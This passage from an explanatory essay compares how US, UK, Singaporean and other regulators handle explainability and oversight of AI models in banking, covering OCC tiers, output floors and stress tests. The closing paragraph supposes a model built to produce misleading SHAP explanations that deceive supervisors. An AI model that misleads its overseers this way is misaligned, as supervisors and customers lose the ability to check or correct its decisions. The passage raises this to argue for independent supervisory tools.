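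Earlier American guidance was more explicit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) that had bank examiners assess whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. The OCC withdrew that handbook, and 1997 guidance on credit scoring, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance. Refused customers must still be given reasons, because that duty comes from Regulation B.

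### The gap for generative and agentic AI

The April guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, such as language models. The only reason the agencies give is that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. A lender that replaced a tree-based credit model with a language model would move from a system covered by detailed advice to one covered by a footnote, even though the language model is harder to explain and its answers can vary from run to run.

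American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the rest for themselves. The exclusion is defensible because the methods in the guidance suit models that turn data into numerical estimates, and advice written in April might have been out of date by the autumn. The agencies also said they would seek public comment on banks' use of AI. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report from October, cites unnamed sources who said that US regulators were still asking whether banks could track and audit their AI agents' decisions and shut the agents down.

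The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", as the US government now does. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), it scales controls to the harm a system could do and gives four illustrative tiers. The lowest tier covers tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that instant credit decisions and payment agents that act on their own are in the highest tier.

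Like the April guidance, the framework creates no new requirements for banks. It treats explanation as one consideration among several. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the ability to explain *or trace* a system's outputs with factors such as whether someone can reverse its decisions and how sensitive its data is.

Tracing an output is much easier than explaining it. Suppose an agent rejects a company's application for a bank account. A complete log would show that it read the company's registration papers, found two news stories and sent a rejection. An auditor could use this log to reconstruct everything the agent did and still not know whether the rejection depended on the news stories. To find out, she would have to rerun the case without them. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says banks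 should consider keeping records sufficient to reconstruct significant actions. If those records included the exact model version, prompt and documents, the bank could also use them for such reruns.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary or when a vendor can change the model. According to PYMNTS, the OCC doesn't count simply clicking "approve" as real oversight. The reviewer needs the skill and information to disagree with the system, and the authority to stop it.

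### How Britain and Singapore compare

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its principles for banks, SS1/23, in 2023. Unlike the American guidance, they are supervisory expectations and deal with explanation directly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the PRA treats a lack of explainability as one of the things that make a model complex. A complex model tends to get a higher risk rating, which brings more frequent and intensive checks. Banks must also ensure that users understand a model's merits and limitations.

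Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this kind of rule somewhat ironic, because it makes explanation matter most for the models that are hardest to explain. But the effect may be useful, because a bank that has to spend more on checking an opaque model will choose one only when the gain is worth the cost, so no ban is needed.

The principles are meant to apply to any technology. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that the PRA had deliberately included points relevant to AI and intended to build on them during the year. It had already discussed with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms how the principles apply to AI, covering explainability, independent validation and monitoring.

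Singapore has paid more attention to customers. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued principles under which firms should give people a way to ask about AI-driven decisions that affect them, appeal against them and have them reviewed. In 2024 MAS observed that there were few established methods for explaining generative AI's outputs or judging whether they are fair. It still included generative AI and agents in the risk management guidelines it proposed in November 2025, whereas the American agencies left them out.

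Countries disagree most sharply about models that a bank buys and doesn't fully understand. Under the central bank's standards in the United Arab Emirates, such a model is unfit for purpose. Japan allows banks to validate it with the best information they can get. Under the April guidance in the US, which recognises that a vendor may withhold its model's code and data, a bank should still develop an understanding of the model and monitor its results. The Emirati rule is the clearest, but applied literally it would exclude most commercial language models, because even their developers don't fully understand them.

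### Can a bank trade explanation for safeguards?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, propose that a supervisor could let a bank use a model that doesn't fully meet explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall in explainability would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is.

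In return, the bank would accept safeguards. It might have to test the model's stability often, sometimes through an outside party, and monitor its outputs continuously. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the model in extreme conditions. If mistakes could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

They suggest tighter limits for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank that uses its own models can't reduce its capital requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. This limit is called an output floor. If the standard method gives £100 million and the bank's model gives £60 million, the floor raises the requirement to £72.5 million. If the supervisor set a floor of 90% for opaque models, the bank would need £90 million. An error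 in the model, whatever its cause, could then leave the bank at most £10 million below the standard figure. This example is simplified, because Basel III applies the floor to a bank's total across all its models.

The output floor is the most convincing part of the proposal because it works even if nobody understands the model. But it reduces the capital the model can save the bank from £27.5 million to £10 million, which may not repay the cost of building the model.

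The case for relying on tests is weaker. Repeatability is easy to check, but a model can be consistently wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest comparing complex models with simpler ones across scenarios with very different inputs, which would at least show where the models disagree. But a bank can prove that one model performs better only where it knows the outcomes, and most of its records come from ordinary years. So the waiver would tend to go to models that do best in ordinary conditions, even though the lack of an explanation matters most in unusual ones.

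Testing can replace much of the explanation when errors cost little and are easy to notice and reverse. If a fraud model wrongly holds up a payment, the customer complains, staff release the money and the bank learns about the error within days. The bank can count such errors and improve the model without knowing exactly how it works. A mortgage model's mistakes are expensive for the applicant, and the bank doesn't find out when the model refuses someone who would have repaid.

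A banking supervisor cannot waive customers' rights. Even if a lender persuades its supervisor that an opaque model is safe enough, a refused customer could still demand specific reasons under Regulation B or an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive. For credit decisions, these rights may therefore set the practical limit on how opaque a model can be.

### Official stress tests

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It recommended that the Bank and the FCA carry out AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI. Breeden rejected the accusation in her April reply. She agreed that stress tests are valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. Instead, she described how AI would feature in the Bank's existing work.

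Her letter covers three dangers. The first is a fall in the value of companies that build AI or that AI might put out of business, which could hurt even a bank that uses no AI. Firms are borrowing more to build AI infrastructure, so such a fall could increasingly cause loan losses too. The second is an attack or technical failure. The Bank is adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and a joint group of authorities and firms has published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools. The third is that AI trading agents will herd into the same trades.

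A bank could pass tests for the first two without anyone examining its credit model or trading agents. The Bank's herding simulations are the only work in the letter that studies agents' responses directly, but they use artificial markets and wouldn't show how any particular firm's agent behaves. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has also asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

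Two other projects deal with explanation itself. The Bank and the FCA set up the AI Consortium in May 2025 to bring together officials and industry. It is studying explainability in generative AI, as well as reliance on a few suppliers, the spread of AI to uses such as trading, and contagion between markets. Breeden promised in the letter that the consortium would publish a report during 2026. The Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm is running Project Noor with authorities in Hong Kong and the UK to develop tools that supervisors can use to examine firms' AI models for themselves.

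Supervisors have good reason to want their own tools, because a firm that produces its own explanations can choose the most flattering method. But if a model was built to produce misleading SHAP explanations, a supervisor who ran SHAP would be misled too. Supervisors would therefore also need the model's decisions on real applications, to compare how it treated similar people.
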